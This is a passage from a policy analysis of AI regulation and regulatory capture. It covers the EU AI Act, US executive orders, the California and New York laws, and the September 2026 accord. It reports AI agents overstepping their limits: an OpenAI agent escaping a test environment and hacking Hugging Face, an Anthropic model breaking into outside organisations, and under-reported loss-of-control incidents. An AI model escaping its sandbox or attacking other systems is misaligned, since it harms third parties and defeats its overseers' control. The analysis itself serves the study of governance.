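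State control also had no consistent connection with safety. In February the government used its power to remove limits a company had set on its own product, and in June to keep powerful models from the public. A state that is independent of AI companies may therefore still make AI more dangerous, particularly if it wants weapons or faster development, so preventing capture may not be enough to make AI safe.

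The events from May onwards best fit a bargain that favours some companies over others. Sources at the leading developers told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid harsher measures. The government gained early access to their models and help with cyber defence, while the companies gained a say in the terms that small competitors mostly lacked. But the favoured company changed. OpenAI won Pentagon business in February but had to delay a release in June, while Anthropic, which had been blacklisted as a supplier, took part in the August meeting. Neither seems to have secured lasting protection.

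This kind of bargain can gradually turn into cultural capture, because officials keep meeting the same few companies in private. It can also turn into firmer state control if Congress gives the president a permanent power to block models. The published text of any future law and how often reviewers ask for changes to a model would help show which is happening, but outsiders have neither because the framework is secret.

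### China's firmer hold on its companies

China is the clearest case of state control among the leading AI countries. Segal writes that Chinese technology companies and the government sometimes want different things, but that the Communist Party is "in command". The party sets long-term strategy and steers private effort towards it. For a decade it has followed a policy of military-civil fusion, which speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to the armed forces. Segal sees this stable relationship as an advantage over the United States, where the fight with Anthropic could slow innovation and make allies distrust American technology.

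The party has shown that it will accept large losses to keep companies in line. In November 2020, regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, days before what would have been the largest such sale in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised them in a speech. The state also holds small stakes in important companies, but the size of a stake is a poor guide to the control it gives. A government-backed fund got a board seat when it bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2021, while the US government got no seat for almost 10% of Intel.

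Chinese companies still have some influence, because the state needs their engineers and wants them to compete with American companies. But they have little protection if the party turns against them. Anthropic could criticise the president, sue the military and keep selling to other customers while judges considered the case. A Chinese AI company that refused an order from the armed forces would have no independent court to appeal to.

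## What happened to the AI rules that were made early

Governments in Europe and the United States made several rules for frontier AI companies between 2023 and 2025, before the industry spent heavily on the 2026 elections. If early regulation prevents capture, those rules should have stayed strict as the companies grew richer.

AI rules set by statute are harder to undo than those set by executive order. A company that breaks a voluntary pledge risks embarrassment and pressure from officials, but no fixed penalty.

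### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with duties that were to start in stages. One set covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Another covers general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce the risks they pose to society, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

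The duties for powerful models almost failed to become law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules, arguing that the risks come from how people use AI rather than the technology. France had a promising developer to protect, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties and mostly got them.

Pressure on the Act grew after it passed. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned European leaders that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Later that year, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk uses and general-purpose models.

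The European Commission proposed changes that November in a package called the digital omnibus. Parliament approved the AI part in June 2026, and member states gave final approval on June 29, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that most high-risk duties will now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months late. The high-risk duties for AI built into regulated products will start in August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026 as planned.

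The companies got 16 of the 24 months of delay they wanted for the rules on high-risk uses, but no comparable delay for the rules on general-purpose models, which are the part of the Act most relevant to superintelligence.

In its proposal, the Commission said the postponement was needed because the technical standards for companies were late and many member states had not yet set up the authorities to apply the rules. Both claims were true, and they would have been good reasons for a delay even if no company had asked for one. But politicians also argued, as companies did, that the package would reduce costs and protect Europe's competitiveness. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the aim was to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions.

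Whether the change harmed the public is also debatable. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus mostly delayed the requirements without fixing this. The omnibus also made some rules stricter. According to *EU AI Act implementation*, an academic summary by ALFIE, it expanded restrictions on AI used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The postponement may still meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, but the unfinished standards make this hard to prove.

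### The first attempt to enforce the Act

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce developers' duties for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office a reason to act. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations, also during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

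Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin in December or January. On the record, the Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The case may depend on the Act's original exemption for research, which some lawyers argue puts tests inside a laboratory beyond the Commission's reach. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. When legislators agreed on the exemption, they probably had no reason to expect that a model under test would attack another company. Lobbying has largely failed to weaken the Act here, but the Act may not cover these incidents.

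### Federal orders and the fight over state laws

The main early US federal rule on AI was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to require developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

A change of party would probably have ended Biden's order even without lobbying or other help from AI companies. At a rally in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel it, five weeks after Biden signed it and well before prominent technology investors endorsed him. He presented this as a matter of free speech. The 2024 Republican platform described the order as a burden on innovation and a way to promote left-wing ideas. The race argument became prominent only afterwards, when Trump's replacement order set a goal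 of global dominance in AI.

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute at the same time as the order, and the institute survived. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 but kept a staff that could test models. An organisation with employees and a budget can apparently outlast the order that accompanied it, though with a different mission.

With no federal rules to fight, the companies turned to state laws. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and asked for relief from hundreds of state AI bills, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would weaken America's lead over China. This is clear evidence of a company using the AI race to ask for federal preemption of state laws.

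House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill that May. Senator Ted Cruz, who had just chaired a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", championed a version in the Senate. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Like Stigler's veterinarians, the AI companies faced organised opponents, including Republican governors, state attorneys general, child-safety groups and musicians.

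Supporters tried again in November to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the attempt, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congressional leaders left preemption out of the final bill.

Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on December 11, 2025. In it he described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and called for AI companies to be free of cumbersome regulation. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too strict. But an order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the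 law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and there is little federal law on AI.

At the end of September 2026, Congress had still passed neither a preemption law nor federal safety rules, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in AI had made the recommendations of a House task force obsolete in less than two years. Waiting may therefore teach legislators less than Callander assumes, because some of what they learn goes out of date before they use it.

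### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company promised to:

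- set up "robust internal controls" on its models,
- hire an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls work,
- have a committee of its board review the results.

The controls should track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and stop it from hacking other systems. The text leaves open whether Congress should later turn these steps into law. Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

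Nobody outside the companies can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced mechanism for upholding it. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The Boeing employees who did safety checks for the FAA were also paid by the company they were checking. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary on the accord, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is reasonable, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements.

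The accord became slightly more specific in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January 2027, and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

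The companies agreed on these dates with a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. One of its vice chairs is Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, which backs Leading the Future. Another is Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Kupor's background suggests sympathy with the industry, but Michael has recently tried to make Anthropic obey the government.

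On the day of the signing, Trump said that there was no second place in the race with China, and he used the race as a reason to avoid restrictions. He also said that America was "leading by a lot" and therefore had little reason to cooperate with China. He treated the lead as a reason to avoid an agreement, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' model would suggest using it to take more precautions. If small and large leads both count against regulation, better intelligence about China would do little to change the policy.

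The outcome resembles what OpenAI requested in March 2025, although OpenAI got only a voluntary partnership with the federal government and not relief from state laws. The resemblance does not prove that OpenAI caused the outcome. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for slower development, also signed, though he said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Trump opposed federal legislation in any case.

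The US government has encouraged other countries to take a similar approach. In September it got G20 members to back principles that discourage new regulatory bodies for AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). G20 leaders were due to consider formally adopting them in December.

### California and New York

California came close to regulating catastrophic AI risks in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

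OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. One amendment limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The legislature passed the weakened bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

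OpenAI had argued in a letter to Wiener that national rules would better protect America's lead in AI. Newsom instead objected in his veto message that the bill selected models by their size and cost, although a smaller model used in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous. But he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly one year after the veto he signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It also selects models by size, measured by the computing power used to train them, so size can't have been his whole objection to SB 1047. The bigger difference is that SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a release. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow their own published plans and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic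 endorsed SB 53, and the industry opposed it less strongly than it had opposed SB 1047.

New York went through a similar process in less time. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Technology companies and investors campaigned against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law.

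| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
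| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul justified the changes as a matter of consistency, saying New York was building on California's law to create a common standard while the federal government lagged behind. One set of rules is easier for companies to follow than two, but consistency does not explain why New York had to adopt the weaker standard, or why it cut its maximum fine by 90%. Lobbying is a plausible explanation for both, although the governor's public statements do not establish it. Federal pressure may also have made a modest law seem safer, since Trump issued his order against state laws only days before she signed.

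These results fit Peltzman's model, which predicts weakened rules more often than no rules at all. Both states kept the cheap duties and dropped the expensive one. Publishing a safety plan costs a large developer little, particularly if it already has one, while holding back a finished model for months could cost billions.

The order of events does not support a simple version of the timing argument. SB 1047 failed in 2024, before the industry had a large super PAC of its own. SB 53 passed in 2025, and Illinois has since passed a law that its sponsors rank with California's and New York's, even though the companies were spending more on politics than ever. Laws became easier to pass over this period, but those that passed demanded less than SB 1047. Growing public concern about AI may have offset the companies' growing power.

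The sponsors of the three state laws do not think their laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues asked the companies to negotiate a way to slow development together, with outside checks. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Bores had already lost his congressional primary.

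### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges about 700 agents attacked the platform over two and a half days. According to the same article, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack entirely foreseeable.

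In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found. The company also pointed to its technical reports on the incident and to stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claims.

Bonta relied on two general laws that are much older than frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. This somewhat supports Dickinson's preference for general law.

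SB 53 fits the incident less well. It requires companies to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, so a developer may not have to report an escape that hurts nobody. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not those in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. SB 53 may still matter in court. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a separate class action over the same attack cite it to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted on their own.

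The maximum penalty depends on how a judge counts violations, because the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each. If the judge counted each of the 80 incidents once for each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the maximum would be $400,000. If the judge counted a million misled users as separate violations, it would be $2.5 billion. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either sum.

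The suit could also give voluntary pledges some legal force. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If that argument succeeds, a company that promised independent audits under the September accord and then ignored the results could face a similar claim. But companies could reduce that risk by promising less, and lawsuits usually come after the harm.

### Which forms of rule survived

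| Rule | Form | What happened | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | Executive order | New president revoked it after 15 months | Not in force |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Statute | Duties survived an attempt to replace them with codes of conduct | In force; the EU can impose fines |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Statute | EU postponed most duties before they began | Most start in December 2027 |
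| SB 1047 | Bill | Legislators softened it; governor vetoed it | Never became law |
| SB 53 | Statute | Narrower successor to SB 1047 | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Statute | Governor obtained weaker terms as a condition of signing | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| September 2026 accord | Voluntary pledge | Companies agreed on first deadlines | No outside enforcement |

The statutes have lasted better than the executive order, as expected, because they are legally harder to undo. Trump needed only one signature to remove Biden's reporting rule, but opponents of SB 53 need the California legislature, Congress or a judge to remove it, and they have not yet persuaded any of them. The accord is too recent to compare, although some of its promises resemble ones that seven AI companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023, which did not prevent the incidents of 2026.

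Statutes can also carry much larger penalties than SB 53 does. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the AI Act's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The two laws could fail for different reasons. The EU might not dare to fine American companies that much while Trump threatens tariffs, and a rich company might treat California's fine as a small cost of doing business.

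Most of the weakening happened before the rules took effect. Legislators narrowed SB 1047 before they passed it, Hochul changed the RAISE Act before signing it, and the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties weeks before they were due to start. Rules may be safer once they take effect, because companies that have paid to comply don't want competitors to avoid the same cost. This is only a reasonable guess, since only a few of these duties have started. If it is right, passing a law early does not help much unless its duties also start early. Opponents of the AI Act used the two years between its passage and the planned start of the high-risk duties to push for a delay.

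### How much of this the race explains

The race argument appears most clearly at the US federal level, in OpenAI's submission, the December 2025 order and Trump's remarks about the accord. It is missing from Newsom's veto message and Hochul's explanation. In Europe the main concerns were costs and falling behind American companies, and the security race with China played little part.

Many of the same companies operate under all three governments, so the rules can be compared. OpenAI and Google have binding duties in the EU, limited duties in California, and mostly voluntary ones under US federal law, apart from export controls and other general powers that officials can use against them. The federal government talks the most about racing and has the weakest safety rules of the three, as we would expect from link 4.

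But Congress rarely regulates technology companies even when no rival is involved. It has never passed a general privacy law, while the EU has had strict privacy rules for years and California passed its own in 2018. The same pattern would probably have appeared without a race. And although the White House and the industry were both invoking China when the Senate voted on preemption, only one senator out of a hundred supported it. So far the race argument has done more to block new federal rules than to remove existing ones.

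Three statutes on frontier models are too few to show that early statutes last. If each had only a 50% chance of surviving until now, all three would still have survived about one time in eight by luck, and more often if their fates are linked, as those of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act clearly are. Choosing a different set of laws could also lead to a different conclusion. Colorado, for example, passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in 2024 and postponed it the next year, before any of it had taken effect.

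The three statutes are also recent. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, whereas Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research went almost untested for 25 years. None of the three has yet stopped a company from doing something it badly wanted to do. Until a statute does that, its survival may only mean that companies have had little reason to attack it.

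## Proposals for early rules, and the objection that they would entrench the largest companies

To address the timing problem, Callander proposes deciding who will regulate AI before anyone knows what the rules should be. A legislature can give an agency authority while the industry is still weak, and the agency can work out the details later. Other proposals would also have governments act early to get things they might not be able to get later, such as records of who owns AI chips and the legal power to stop a release. Critics reply that the largest companies would gain most from such rules.

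### A regulator chosen in advance

Callander suggests a new agency that deals only with AI. He asks how American finance might differ if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s rather than after. A more modest option is to assign AI clearly to an existing agency, because when several agencies could claim authority, companies and campaigners can seek out the one most favorable to them.

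This remedy aims at link 4, in which governments drop or soften rules. Once a law gives an agency authority, the industry has to get the law changed to remove that authority, and a minority in the US Senate can usually block the change. A minority could also block the law that creates the agency. The agency's protection has weakened since Callander wrote in 2025, because the Supreme Court now lets presidents dismiss members of independent commissions at will, so an industry that persuades the president may not need to persuade the Senate.

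Callander acknowledges that the industry could capture such an agency. An agency that oversees only five or six companies seems especially vulnerable, because those companies would be the obvious next employers for its staff. Staff at an agency that regulates several industries would have more potential employers, but the agency might give AI less attention. The split of the Atomic Energy Commission suggests that neither kind of agency should be responsible for promoting AI.

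### Separating wealth from political strength

Callander's other proposal addresses link 3, in which companies gain money, access and control of information. He would let AI companies grow rich but stop any one of them from gaining everything it needs for political power. For example, the law could separate the richest businesses from those that employ many people and have a message the public likes. Developers of large models might then be barred from owning the companies that build applications on those models.

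This would be hard to impose on a company like Google, which trains models and also runs a search engine and a cloud business. Breaking it up would take a great deal of political strength, which legislatures are losing in Callander's account. Companies could also use the remedy against one another. For example, a developer with no cloud business would gain from a rule that barred cloud companies from training models.

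Splitting money from jobs may not be enough. The crypto industry, which Callander cites as a warning, gained its influence mainly through money. Individuals such as Greg Brockman and Marc Andreessen also supplied much of the AI industry's election money in 2026, and separating the companies would not affect them. Limits on political spending would address the problem more directly, but the Supreme Court has long treated independent spending on elections as protected speech.

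### Keeping restraint possible

Winter and Bullock propose in *Radical Optionality* that governments prepare to regulate without yet imposing heavy rules. Governments would build up expertise, legal powers and access to information, so that officials could act quickly if AI turned out to need strict control. Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers instead of companies, so the objection that rules create barriers to entry applies less to this proposal than to most.

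Barnett has a similar aim but focuses on hardware. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A government could therefore record new chips as they leave the factory and track them to their owners. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially if they were smuggled.

The records matter because governments can control the training of AI models much more easily than their use. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. Chip tracking addresses link 5, in which the loss of control becomes hard to reverse, because a government elected on a promise to restrain AI could act sooner if it already knew where the chips were.

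Military secrecy could weaken such a register. Barnett expects governments to resist including chips in secret military data centres, and companies that do military work might claim the same secrecy for their own buildings. The register could also give the state more control over companies, because a president who knew where every chip was would have another way to pressure them.

Mandatory reporting aims at link 3, since officials would no longer depend on what companies chose to tell them. It works only if someone can check the reports. In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of disclosing only some of its incidents to the public, and a company that decides what counts as an incident can always find reasons to leave some out. Winter and Bullock would therefore also give employees a secure way to report risks to the government and protect them from retaliation.

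OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why employees might want that protection. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight committees that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They said they had worked within the norms of the time and denied being the source of a press leak. This is their account, and they acknowledge that others are circulating. A law that protected only reports to government would not cover much of what they defend, which is everyday cooperation with outside safety organisations.

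Resident inspectors could notice problems that nobody reports. The NRC has stationed them at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. But inspectors who see the same engineers every day may come to share their view of what is normal, a form of the cultural capture that Carpenter and Moss describe. Moving inspectors between companies would reduce this risk, but they would know less about each company.

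### Competing private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a central government regulator would struggle to adapt fast enough and would also be a poor choice politically. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Participation would be voluntary. Developers certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

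The certifying bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and the government would oversee them to keep them from competing by being lenient. This design is meant to address links 3 and 4 by removing the single office that an industry could capture. R Street makes a similar case for private governance, arguing that competition between rule makers lowers the risk of capture and that a body with poor standards would lose credibility and customers.

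One of R Street's examples is credit-rating agencies, which help investors judge how risky a loan is. Before the 2008 crash, these agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed, and the banks selling the securities paid for the ratings. The agencies' reputations suffered only after the damage was done. AI certifiers might depend on their customers even more, because there are few frontier developers. A certifier with two such clients could lose half its income by offending one.

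The protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to join, but it adds to the risk because lawsuits would otherwise still put pressure on developers if the certifier failed. Ball limits the protection to misuse by customers, so a developer would presumably still be liable if its agents attacked another company on their own.

Ball's system would cover companies instead of individual models. He argues that a rule for models above a fixed size will eventually reach smaller firms, because today's most advanced models will soon be ordinary. Developers also update their models almost every week, which makes it hard to say when one model ends and another begins. A company is easier to define, and the regulator could examine how it handles models it uses only internally.

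### The companies ask for limits

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on September 12, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that one was needed because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

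His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

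On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a possible law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes its main terms:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
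- A much more capable model could not help develop later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that period.
- The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, following a defined procedure.

The tests and evaluators are meant to address link 3, because officials would no longer depend on the companies' own accounts. The power to block a model is meant to address link 4. A defined procedure would leave officials less room for favours than the secret framework of August 2026. The waiting period would slow the part of the race in which AI builds better AI.

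Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated how much time such measures would gain. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all office work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
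| Six-week delay to one large training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |

Even the strictest of these measures would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei hoped for. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. His plan therefore accepts part of the race argument, and this limits how strict the plan can be.

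The other leading companies made similar appeals on the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control of AI.

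OpenAI's proposal is much vaguer than Anthropic's. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Downes (2026), an education technology writer, dismissed OpenAI's memo as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, since OpenAI presents it as a starting point. But an evolving limit doesn't restrain any company until someone outside the companies sets its level.

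All of these proposals leave openings for capture. If developers measured perplexity themselves, they could choose a test text that gave a favorable score. A company could avoid the waiting period by dividing one large improvement into several small ones, none big enough to count as a much more capable model. Embedded evaluators need the company's cooperation. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it cannot veto reports by the evaluators it has admitted, but it can require narrow redactions. A law could let a judge or a public agency settle disputes over redactions.

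### The request for an antitrust exemption

Antitrust law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. Companies might want such an agreement anyway, because in a race like the one Armstrong and colleagues model, a team that slows down alone is likely to lose.

AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term means building a defence against competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulations and an antitrust exemption at once. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion and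 did not name Anthropic.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had worked on a narrow antitrust exemption earlier in the year. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and argued that safety talks could go ahead without one.

On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement when Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described the pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government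 to support a global effort.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Fortune, they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. Their lead lawyer said that private agreements between powerful companies were themselves a danger to humanity. Public statements of support made on the same day are weak evidence of a secret deal, although courts can infer an agreement from conduct.

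An antitrust exemption would address the race between companies, which resembles link 1 on a smaller scale. It could also create the kind of cartel that the Civil Aeronautics Board ran for the airlines. Suppose the three leading companies agree to release no new model for six months. The agreement might prevent an accident, but it would also stop the companies from taking customers from each other, and they might use meetings about the agreement to discuss prices.

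A narrow exemption could reduce that danger, for example one that covers only safety measures, requires an official at every meeting and expires after a year. The companies may not need any exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, finds that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Justice Department, for example, will tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. If such routes are enough for safety, the request for a broad exemption looks more self-serving, by the reasoning Stigler applied to oil import limits.

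The administration's refusal is some evidence against capture, since several of the most powerful AI companies did not get what they asked for. But the government had not required them to slow down either. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement.

### Fixed costs as an entry barrier

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture. He argued that large companies can absorb fixed costs, particularly when they sell a single family of models. He said the system would not work at all for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use, because each would have to meet the same requirements.

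To see the force of this argument, suppose risk assessments, audits and staff cost every developer $10 million a year, and each would otherwise keep 20% of its revenue as profit.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Profit before the rule | Result after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $2 billion | Profit of $1.99 billion |
| $500 million | 2% | $100 million | Profit of $90 million |
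| $20 million | 50% | $4 million | Loss of $6 million |

The rule would barely burden the largest company, but the smallest would have to raise its prices steeply, find a buyer or close, even if its models were harmless. If it closed, some of its customers would move to the largest company, which could easily earn more from them than the $10 million it spent on compliance. The largest company would then have reason to support even a rule that did nothing for safety.

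Waiting also costs money. A new company with enough cash for a year would use up about a quarter of it during a 90-day review, whereas an established company could cover its expenses with sales of its existing models.

R Street adds that competition may lead AI companies to seek relief from the state. It reports that leadership in AI has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. The largest companies are already organised politically, and they can use their expertise to influence which companies a rule covers.

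This can happen without anyone being dishonest. R Street applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", which takes its name from American bans on selling alcohol. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the bans closed their legal competitors. In AI, safety campaigners would supply the moral case and large developers the lobbyists. The campaigners' support also makes the rules harder to attack, since opposing them looks like indifference to danger.

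The objection is strongest against licences and detailed technical standards that apply to everyone. It also fits the politics of late 2026, when the companies asking for rules were the ones already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down.

### Thresholds, public money and small models

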